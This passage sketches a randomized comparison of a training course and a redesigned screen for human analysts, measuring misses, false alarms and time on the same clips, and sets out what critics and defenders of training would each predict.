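A direct comparison would randomly assign analysts to a course, a redesigned screen, both or neither, and measure their misses, false alarms and time taken on the same clips. If critics of training are right, analysts with only the new screen should do nearly as well as those who also take the course. Defenders of training would expect the analysts without the course to fall behind over several weeks, as they learn to click through the new screen.
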